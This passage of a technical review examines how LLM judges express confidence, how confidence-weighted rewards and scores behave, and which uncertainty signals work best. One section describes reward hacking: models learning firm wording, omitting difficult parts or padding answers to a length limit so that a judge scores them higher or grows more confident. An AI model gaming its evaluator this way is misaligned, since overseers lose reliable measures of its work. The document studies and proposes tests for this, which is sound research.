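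| Judge | Share of comparisons used to measure its errors | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges whose ranking was usually wrong. With GPT-4.1, whose ranking was usually right, the correction did more harm than good when it was based on few labels. With more labels, it helped on balance. A company with only a handful of labels might therefore do better to report the uncorrected ranking and say the gaps are uncertain.

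Stated confidence can also show which items people should label. The glide-py documentation page *Uncertainty scores available* describes a method that sends people more of the conversations where the judge is least reliable and still produces an average corrected for bias. The judge's uncertainty then leads to more human labels and a narrower confidence interval instead of a lower score.

### Whose work draws doubt?

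Penalizing low confidence makes a ranking unfair if one system's work lowers the judge's confidence for reasons unrelated to quality. Cautious wording is a likely cause. Earlier English-language tests found that some judges give lower scores to answers containing phrases such as "I think", even when people consider the answers correct.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, looked for the same bias in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In their pilot, based on five factual questions, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 19 of 20 correct answers with direct wording (95%) but only 12 of 20 with hedged wording (60%).

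Much of that difference came from flaws in the test. Datta and Baitalik read the judge's errors and found that some hedged answers were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. They rewrote the sentence templates and expanded the test to 320 questions, which gave 5,120 answers across the four languages. Half of the answers were hedged, and half were correct. The judge then accepted 99.84% of the correct direct answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. Seven of the ten remaining errors arose because the test counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

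The bias did not disappear when the judge compared two answers side by side:

| Pair of answers (1,280 of each) | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged one correct, direct one wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never preferred a wrong answer because it sounded sure. But when two answers were equally correct, it nearly always chose the direct one, even though it could have called a tie. This could badly distort a ranking based on comparisons. If two systems answered the same 80% of questions correctly and the only difference was that one hedged, the direct one would win about 82% of the comparisons and lose fewer than 1%.

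Datta and Baitalik's result shows that badly written test items can create most of an apparent bias. It doesn't rule out a penalty in other settings, such as the job interviews mentioned earlier, because they used a single judge model and each question had a short reference answer that may have favoured direct wording.

They recorded only the judge's verdicts, so their study doesn't show whether hedged answers also lower the judge's stated confidence. If they do, a multiplier would penalise cautious systems even when the judge accepts every answer. A company could check this by adding hedges to a sample of answers and comparing the judge's stated confidence before and after. For database queries, it could make the same comparison after rewriting correct queries in a less familiar but equivalent form.

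### Shrinking the reward or shrinking the update

When a judge's scores train a model, they act as *rewards*. The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and an *update* makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. One can multiply either the reward or the size of the update by the judge's confidence.

The table shows the difference for four answers to the same question. The last three columns give the push each answer receives. A positive number makes the answer more likely.

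| Judge's score | Confidence | Confidence ignored | Reward multiplied | Update multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.20 | +0.31 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.09 | −0.20 |

If confidence multiplies the reward, the second answer's reward drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and training discourages that answer more than it discourages the two mediocre ones. If confidence multiplies the update instead, training still encourages the answer, but half as strongly.

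Shrinking the update also weakens the effect of failing grades that the judge doubts, which a multiplier on the reward can't do. This makes it the better option in principle, and it is closer to what most recent training methods do. AdaRubric, whose linear multiplier lowers the score itself, reported only a small gain in training.

### COSE: smaller updates from doubtful grades

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, train a model on questions that it writes, answers and grades itself. Their method, COSE, multiplies each update on an answer by

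$$w = \text{clip}(v \times c_V \times c_J,\; 0.1,\; 1)$$

Here *v* is the model's rating of the question, *c<sub>V</sub>* is its confidence in that rating, and *c<sub>J</sub>* is its confidence in the grade of the answer. "Clip" means that a product below 0.1 counts as 0.1, so even very doubtful grades have a little influence.

In one example, the model correctly calculates the speed of a train, and its answer gets a weight of 0.78 × 0.91 × 0.94, or 0.67. In another, a 240-litre tank fills at 12 litres a minute and leaks 4 litres a minute. The model says the tank takes 20 minutes to fill, but the right answer is 30. The judge gives this answer a middling score with a confidence of 0.31. Its weight is just under 0.1, so the wrong answer has about a seventh as much influence as the correct one.

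When Wei and colleagues removed the weights, the average maths score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters fell from 79.6% to 69.3%, and its general reasoning score fell from 85.4% to 80.7%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost 12.5 points in maths. The weights also include the question's rating, so confidence may not explain the whole difference.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. It is hard to believe that the smallest model rose from 30% to 83% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Wei and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B scored 93% on the knowledge test MMLU before any training, but *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which has four of the same authors, reports 78% for the same model. The confidence of 0.31 looks odd too. COSE calculates confidence from how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible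 next tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an average of 0.31 would mean the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 3,700 equally likely tokens, which is hardly possible in readable text. The comparison with and without weights is more informative than the headline gains, but it needs independent replication.

### Score times confidence as a training weight

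Pan and colleagues multiply the judge's score by its confidence, as a linear multiplier does, but use the product to set how much the model learns from each example. In their method, called *self-distillation*, a model attempts a question. The model, seeing only the question, then learns to match the predictions of a second copy that sees both the question and the attempt. A doubtful attempt therefore has less influence, but the training doesn't push the model away from it.

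The judge is the original model, which stays fixed during training. It rates each attempt from 1 to 5, and its confidence depends on how strongly its probabilities favour one rating. The full weight is the average of two terms: the judge's score multiplied by its confidence, and the model's own uncertainty while writing the attempt. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on 11 reasoning benchmarks.

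| Training weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 61.6% |
| Judge's score | 68.4% |
| Judge's score × confidence | 70.1% |
| Model's own uncertainty, without the judge | 69.9% |
| Both terms | 70.5% |

Multiplying the score by confidence raised accuracy by 1.7 points. The score alone hardly distinguished between attempts, because at least 99% of them received a 4 or a 5 at the steps where Pan and colleagues reported scores. But a weight that ignored the judge did almost as well. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

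Pan and colleagues also had gpt-5.6-sol rate 200 of the attempts. The judge's score alone explained 21% of the variation in these ratings, its confidence alone explained 39%, and both together explained 59%. In this set-up, confidence predicted the ratings better than the score did, although the ratings came from another AI judge and not from people.

### Weighting several judgments of the same answer

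*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence-weighted average of two judges' ratings as the reward. Its method, RaRE, calculates the mean and variance of each judge's rating from the probabilities the judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, then weights that mean by 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, and the other gives 1 and 5 a 50% probability each. The first judge has a weight of 1. The second has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2, or about 3.8, compared with a plain average of 3.5. If both judges were equally unsure, the weights would cancel and the reward would equal the plain average, with no reduction for uncertainty.

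RaRE also ignores answers on which the two judges strongly disagree. It gives them the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so that they cause no update. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the results for a model with 4 billion parameters were:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.257 |
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Two judges, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
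| Two judges, weighted, without strong disagreements | 0.364 |

Weighting by confidence beat the best single judge only after Liu and colleagues also removed the disagreements. On a set of science questions, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant over five training runs.

The HealthBench results may also vary a lot from run to run. In one series of tests, ignoring the 2% of answers with the strongest disagreement lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while ignoring 5% raised it to 0.330. Such a small change to the data is unlikely to matter that much, so part of the difference is probably noise. Noise may also have affected a comparison of confidence measures, in which weighting each judge by its highest rating probability instead of the variance gave a score of 0.214, worse than no training.

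A third approach weights the parts of a grade. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, apply it to rubrics, which divide a grade into yes-or-no criteria. They ask the judge about each criterion in six wordings and measure how much the replies agree. They then compare this agreement with about 2,000 labelled judgments, using a statistical method, *conformal prediction*. A criterion's weight rises with the share of labelled judgments that were at least as far from the correct label as the new judgment would be if its verdict were right.

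The weights for one answer always add up to 1, so doubt can raise a score as well as lower it. Suppose an answer meets three of four criteria, which would give 75% with equal weights. If the judge doubts the failed criterion and its weight falls to a quarter of the others', the score rises to 3/3.25, or 92%. If the judge instead doubts one of the passes to the same degree, the score falls to 2.25/3.25, or 69%. A confidence multiplier would lower the score in both cases.

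The weights made all three judges more accurate at choosing the better of two answers on all five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. In training, Qwen3-8B's win rate on a test of chatbot answers was 76.5% with the weights, compared with 61.9% with equal weights, and its accuracy on hard science questions was 65.7%, compared with 55.1%. Part of the improvement comes from taking a majority vote over the six wordings, though the weights usually mattered more on the benchmarks.

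The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often a correct judgment receives a very low weight. It doesn't ensure that wrong judgments receive low weights, and a mistake that the judge repeats in all six wordings will receive full weight. The guarantee also requires the labelled judgments to resemble the new ones, which becomes less likely as training changes the model's answers.

### Can a model learn to win the judge's assurance?

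If the reward is score times confidence, a model can increase it by doing better work or by making the judge more sure. Suppose a careful analysis scores 0.9 with a confidence of 0.7, and a simpler one scores 0.7 with full confidence. The rewards are 0.63 and 0.70, so training favours the simpler analysis. Some of this might be welcome, because work that is easy to check is useful. But the incentive would also favour firm wording, familiar phrases and leaving out the difficult parts.

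The training run in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* offers some indirect evidence. Among attempts rated 4 or 5, the share with both the top rating and high confidence rose from 26.5% at step 50 to 42.8% at step 300. The judge never changed, so its confidence grew because the attempts changed. Benchmark accuracy peaked at step 150 and then fell, while the model's attempts became more convincing to the judge.

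This shows that a judge's growing confidence is not a safe sign of progress, but it doesn't prove that the model learned to make the judge more confident. Confidence was never a reward and affected only how much the model learned from each attempt. The model also became more certain of its own predictions during training, and a judge built from the same model may be more confident when rating predictable text.

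Models can learn to please a judge in ways that don't improve their work. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with gpt-oss-120b as the only judge, 97% of its answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. Under that limit, it scored 0.208 on a sample of HealthBench, while the untrained model scored 0.266. With a much higher limit it did better than the untrained model, so the long answers had some value. The rewards in that run didn't include the judge's confidence, and multiplying by it would give the model one more quirk of the judge to exploit.

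In COSE, the same model writes and grades the answers, so training on the answers also changes the grader, which could become more confident without becoming more accurate. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that confident but wrong grades may reinforce errors over many rounds.

A direct test would train one model on plain scores and another on scores multiplied by confidence, using the same fixed judge, and then ask people to grade both models' work. If the judge were more confident in its grades for the second model's work but people graded that work no higher than the first model's, the multiplier would have rewarded the model for raising the judge's confidence without improving the work.

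## Are there better signals of doubt than the judge's own statement?

A replacement for stated confidence mainly needs to discriminate better, meaning it should be better at separating right grades from wrong ones, because human labels can correct poor calibration but not poor discrimination. Researchers have tried the judge's token probabilities, its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, panels of judges, the judge's internal states and its record of past errors. Several of these signals are better calibrated than stated confidence, but few discriminate much better.

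### Token probabilities

Token probability is the probability a judge assigns to the token (a word or part of a word) that states its verdict. Getting it takes no extra call to the judge, but the provider has to return it, and Anthropic and Google don't for their current models.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, measured these probabilities for six general-purpose judges on the answers of two Llama 2 chatbots. The average probability of the verdict was 0.797 when the judges chose between two answers and 0.654 when they gave a mark from 0 to 9. GPT-4o's average for marks was only 0.417, a level at which STEF would halve the score.

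A low probability for the chosen mark may reflect only slight doubt, such as between a 6 and a 7. On a long scale, the spread of the probabilities is therefore more useful than the highest probability, and some training methods use it to weight rewards.

The judges gave their verdicts much higher probabilities when they had to write out their reasoning first. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.699 to 0.940, and Llama-3-70B's from 0.791 to 0.999. Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that after a judge has written several sentences in favour of answer A, "A" is almost the only verdict that can follow. In that case, a high probability shows only that the verdict fits the reasoning, which may still be wrong.

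Their own test with questions about the 2024 Olympics supports the second explanation. All six judges reasoned first, and each had an average probability of at least 0.968. But the best judge's F1 score was only 0.678, on an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect.

The probabilities were somewhat informative. GPT-4o was right on 68.4% of the pairs where its probability was at least 0.8 and on 62.5% of those between 0.6 and 0.8. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were 68.0% and 36.4%. But GPT-4o's probabilities averaged 0.968, so at most 16% of them can have been below 0.8, and a threshold of 0.8 would miss most of its errors.

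Token probabilities might also favour models from the judge's own family. When Llama2-70B graded Llama2-7B, its marks had an average probability of 0.953, far above the other judges, and the marks were also higher. Xie and colleagues suspect that it recognised a familiar style. But they don't report its probabilities for other models' answers under the same prompt, so it may just be a more confident judge.

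### A judge that knows how sure the answers were

In the same paper, Xie and colleagues also trained a judge called ConfiLM to use as evidence the confidence of the models that wrote the answers. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities of all its tokens, turned the average into a phrase such as "highly confident", and put this phrase in the judge's prompt. They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 694 pairs of answers with human verdicts.

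In one Olympic example, two models each wrote a news report about a rugby match. One report had the wrong date, and its average token probability was 0.715, compared with 0.865 for the other. GPT-4o preferred the report with the wrong date because it found it more engaging, while ConfiLM rejected that report because of the date.

ConfiLM had an F1 score of 0.621 on the 220 Olympic pairs, compared with 0.582 for a judge fine-tuned without the confidence phrases. Its largest advantage was in maths (0.510 against 0.333), followed by extraction and writing. It was only a little better at reasoning and slightly worse at role-play. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the training settings that did best on this same test. When they retrained both judges on 600 pairs, ConfiLM again did better on the Olympic questions (0.577 against 0.535), but the two were about equal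 on questions like those in the training data (0.581 against 0.585).

Without the training, four of the six general-purpose judges got worse when the prompt included the confidence phrases. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 0.678 to 0.653. ConfiLM therefore doesn't show that a company can improve a judge just by adding a confidence field to its prompt. It also doesn't measure the judge's own doubt, which a company would need to set a multiplier.

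### Arguing for every verdict

Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a judge sticks to its verdict when it reads arguments for the others. The method has four steps:

1. For each of the *n* possible verdicts, the judge writes an assessment on the assumption that this verdict is right.
2. The judge reads each assessment in turn, and the program records the probability it then gives to every verdict. This produces an *n* × *n* table, which the researchers call a confusion matrix.
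3. The program averages each verdict's probability over all the assessments.
4. The grade counts as low-uncertainty if exactly one average reaches a threshold and belongs to the verdict the judge originally chose. Otherwise it counts as high-uncertainty.

Suppose a judge grades a query "correct". It assigns that verdict a probability of 0.95 after reading the case for "correct" and 0.75 after reading the case against. The average is 0.85, so with a threshold of 0.7 the grade has low uncertainty. If the second probability were 0.10, the average would be about 0.53, and the method would flag the grade because the judge's verdict changes with the argument it has just read.

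The results range from very good to useless. On TruthfulQA, where the judge decides whether an answer is true, Llama-3-70B was right on 91% of its low-uncertainty grades and 50% of the others. Its overall accuracy of 78% implies that about two thirds of the grades had low uncertainty and that AUROC was about 0.76. When scoring news summaries, the same judge was right on 26% of its low-uncertainty grades and 24% of the others.

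On another dataset, all three judges were right on every low-uncertainty grade, but these made up less than 10% of the total. Wagner and colleagues searched for the best threshold for each dataset and judge and describe no separate test set, so the perfect accuracy could be due to luck.

For *n* possible grades, the method takes *n* + *n*² calls in addition to the original grading call. That means 6 extra calls for a yes-or-no verdict and 30 for a five-point scale. Despite the paper's title, the method also needs token probabilities. It would make most sense for a few important yes-or-no grades.

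### Asking the same judge again

Repeated sampling works with any judge and takes one call per repeat. With five repeats of a yes-or-no question, the share of votes for the winning verdict can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which would happen to fall into STEF's three tiers.

Measured agreement falls as the number of repeats rises. When Xie and colleagues asked their six judges to choose between two answers 5, 10 and 20 times, average agreement was 0.812, 0.786 and 0.760 respectively. Small samples exaggerate agreement. Five coin tosses, for example, always produce a majority of at least 60%. An agreement threshold set with five repeats would therefore be too strict for twenty.

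A more basic problem is that a judge can make the same mistake every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small local models mark 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100, and compared the marks with those of nine people.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human marks | 0.275 | 0.340 |
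| Average distance from human marks | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over human marks | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B changed its mark on only eight of the 300 answers. A multiplier based on its agreement with itself would therefore leave nearly all its marks unchanged, although they were 23 points too high on average. Errors by the human markers are unlikely to explain the gap, since their marks correlated at 0.967 with each other. The answers came from a small GPT-2 model, and stronger judges may do better, but stronger models also repeat their mistakes.

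Tian and colleagues found evidence of this on JudgeBench. Besides asking for a confidence number, they asked each judge ten times and, where possible, recorded token probabilities. The table gives the ECE for some of the judges, in percentage points.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Ten repeats | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.2 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
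| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

GPT-4.1 was right on 63% of the pairs under both of the first two methods. Its figures imply that, on average, about 98% of its ten votes on a pair went to the same answer, so its votes nearly always agreed even when it was wrong.

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than repeated sampling for nine of the 14 judges, and than token probability for six of the eight that returned probabilities. This agrees with the test on student answers, where stated confidence was also the best calibrated of the three. But of the five judges for which stated confidence didn't beat repeated sampling, three were DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its output. Judges that reason at length may vary more between attempts, which would make agreement between those attempts more informative. But repeated sampling didn't help o3-mini,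 another reasoning model, so the evidence is mixed.

The best signal can also depend on whether the aim is calibration or discrimination. Token probability discriminated slightly better than stated confidence on two of three collections of student answers. On JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues found that stated confidence discriminated better, with an average AUROC of 0.60 across seven judges, compared with 0.53 for the usual measure based on the most probable tokens. Their judges reasoned before giving a verdict, which may explain why token probabilities did so badly there. *Semantic entropy*, which measures how much sampled replies differ in meaning, reached 0.61, only slightly better than stated confidence.

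### Asking other judges

If several judges make different mistakes, their disagreements should reveal many of those mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

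The judges often failed on the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that *k* correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

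The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but identifying the best judge requires labels. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because each of the three most similar pairs contained models from different families. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

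Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

Disagreement is still a useful signal if a company measures how accurate the panel is with and without it. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the rest, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Using unanimity alone to predict whether the panel is right gives an AUROC of about 0.65, and only 29 of the panel's 280 errors were unanimous. The danger is treating a unanimous panel as nearly infallible. Kohli measured a 9.1% error rate when all nine judges agreed, while nine independent judges would be wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

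### A judge that reads the others' reasons

Voting doesn't use the judges' reasons for their verdicts. Tian and colleagues therefore gave the judges' verdicts, confidences and explanations to another model, which they call a *fuser*, and it produced its own verdict and confidence. The table compares the best fuser, Qwen3-235B, with two ways of combining votes on the same 350 pairs.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
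|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 77.4% | 11.8 | 0.16 |
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 10.8 | 0.16 |
| Best weighted vote | 81.7% | 8.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-235B as fuser | 86.3% | 6.4 | 0.12 |

The fuser overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12, so reading the explanations helped. But the choice of model matters a great deal, as GPT-4o overruled the majority correctly on six pairs and wrongly on 112. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were also worse calibrated as fusers than when judging alone. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 39.3 points to 44.1, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 12.1 to 21.4. The other ten models were better calibrated as fusers.

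Most of them became better calibrated because their accuracy rose. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, gives Qwen3-235B an average confidence of about 89% alone and 93% as a fuser. If the fuser had reported the same confidence for every verdict, equal to its accuracy, its Brier score would have been 0.118, about the same as its actual score. The fuser therefore gives better verdicts, but there is little evidence that its confidence indicates which of them are wrong.

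### Reading the judge's internal states

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations. Radharapu and colleagues trained one to predict whether a judge's verdict is right. The probe takes the activations *h* at the last token of the judge's reply, from a layer near the middle of most of the models, and multiplies each number by a learned weight:

$$c = \text{clip}(w \cdot h + b,\; 0,\; 1)$$

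The probe's weights *w* and constant *b* were learned from 4,000 verdicts with known outcomes by minimising the Brier score. The judge itself didn't change, but it was prompted to mention any doubts in its reasoning so that the probe could pick up traces of those too.

The researchers trained the probe on items from the first two collections in the next table, both part of a dataset called PPE, and tested it on other items from those collections. The probe was not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench. The figures are average ECEs for six judges.

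| Test | Stated confidence | Ten repeats | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correct answers | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

The probe was much better calibrated on the first three tests. It needs only one call to the judge, so it takes about a tenth of the computation of ten repeats. Stated confidence also needs only one call, so the probe has no such advantage over it.

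On RewardBench, where the judges were usually right, the probe was too cautious. One judge, a version of Llama 70B trained for grading, was right 94.4% of the time, but its probe had an ECE of 0.140. If this error was all underconfidence, the probe's average confidence was about 0.80, and STEF would cut a typical score by a fifth. This caution seems more like an ordinary calibration error, probably because the probe was trained on harder items, though Radharapu and colleagues consider it desirable where false positives are especially harmful.

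The probe's advantage in discrimination was very small. On JudgeBench, its AUROC averaged 0.62 across seven judges, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe did worse than stated confidence (0.62 versus 0.64).

The comparison doesn't show how much of the probe's better calibration comes from the activations and how much from the 4,000 labels, because the probe was fitted to the labels and stated confidence was left unadjusted. Isotonic regression or Platt scaling on the same labels would also have lowered the ECE of stated confidence, perhaps to nearly the probe's level. Until someone tests this, a company with 4,000 labels has little reason to start with a probe. It would also need access to the judge's internal states, which rules out most commercial models, and might have to train a new probe whenever the judge changed.

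### A range instead of a score

For marks on a scale, a range can express doubt more clearly than a confidence number. "Between 3 and 5" shows how far off the mark might be, which "4, with 70% confidence" doesn't. *Conformal prediction*, the method behind one of the rubric weightings in training, can produce these ranges from the judge's past errors.

The simplest version measures how far the judge's score was from the human one on *n* labelled grades, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% range, it takes the error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and adds and subtracts it from each new score. With 99 labelled grades, that is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 points, a score of 4 gets a range from 2.8 to 5.2, which covers the marks 3, 4 and 5 on a scale of whole marks from 1 to 5.

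The range is guaranteed to contain the human score with at least 90% probability, whatever the judge's errors look like, as long as the new items are *exchangeable* with the labelled ones (roughly, drawn from the same mix). A new text-to-SQL system or a change in users' questions can break this condition. The 90% is also an average over all items, so the ranges could contain the human score for 97% of easy queries but only 60% of hard ones.

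The simplest version gives every grade a range of the same width, so the width doesn't distinguish doubtful grades from safe ones. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares nine versions that adapt the range to the probabilities the judge assigns to the marks 1 to 5. These versions need token probabilities but only one call per grade.

The next table shows GPT-4o mini's results with the version they consider the best compromise, before rounding to possible marks. The target was 90%.

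| Items | Average width | Ranges that contain the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency with the source | 0.69 | 90.9% |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% |
| Summaries, relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% |
| Summaries, coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% |
| Reasoning problems, four sets | 1.75 to 2.96 | 84.0% to 85.9% |

The ranges for consistency are narrow enough to be useful. Those for coherence cover about two thirds of the scale, which accurately reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help much in deciding whether a summary is good.

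The ranges for reasoning problems contained the labelled mark 84% to 86% of the time, averaged over 30 random splits, which is short of the 90% target. Sheng and colleagues point to the small datasets, with about 100 labelled items each, but that can't be the whole explanation. Having few labels should make the results vary more from one split to the next, yet the method guarantees an average of at least 90% if its conditions hold. The shortfall suggests that something in the procedure broke those conditions, such as using the same labels to fit the ranges and to set their width. Rounding the ends of the ranges to possible marks raised the averages to between 86.9% and 90.1%.

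The midpoint of a range can also replace the judge's score. For GPT-4o mini's fluency scores, this cut the average gap with human scores from 1.98 to 0.49 points. The rank correlation with human scores rose only from 0.22 to 0.33, so much of the gain probably came from correcting the judge's overall tendency to score too high or too low. Unlike a multiplier, the midpoint can raise a score that is too low.

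A company that wants a cautious score could use the lower end of the range. If the 90% range is valid, the human score falls below its lower end at most 10% of the time on average. This penalty has a clear meaning, unlike multipliers of 0.8 and 0.5.

### The signals side by side

In the final table, the ECE and AUROC figures for stated confidence, repeated sampling and the probe are JudgeBench averages from Radharapu and colleagues. The other rows come from different judges and tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

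| Signal | Access required | Calls per grade | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Any judge | 1 | ECE 0.16 | AUROC 0.60 |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 1 | Worse than stated confidence for six of eight judges | AUROC 0.53 on JudgeBench, 0.62 to 0.66 on student answers |
| Arguing for every verdict | Token probabilities | 6 extra for yes or no, 30 extra for five marks | Gives only a high or low label | AUROC about 0.76 on true-or-false grades, near chance on summaries |
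| Repeated sampling | Any judge | About 10 | ECE 0.19 | AUROC 0.61 (semantic entropy) |
| Panel agreement | Several judges | 1 per judge | Unanimous verdicts right 91% of the time | AUROC about 0.65 from unanimity alone |
| Fuser | Several judges that explain their verdicts | 1 per judge, plus 1 | ECE from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the fuser | Best fuser's Brier score no better than a constant's |
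| Linear probe | Internal states and about 4,000 labels | 1 | ECE 0.09, but 0.13 on easy items | AUROC 0.62 |
| Conformal range | Token probabilities and labelled scores | 1 | 90% ranges contain the human score 84% to 91% of the time | Not measured; width varies with the item |
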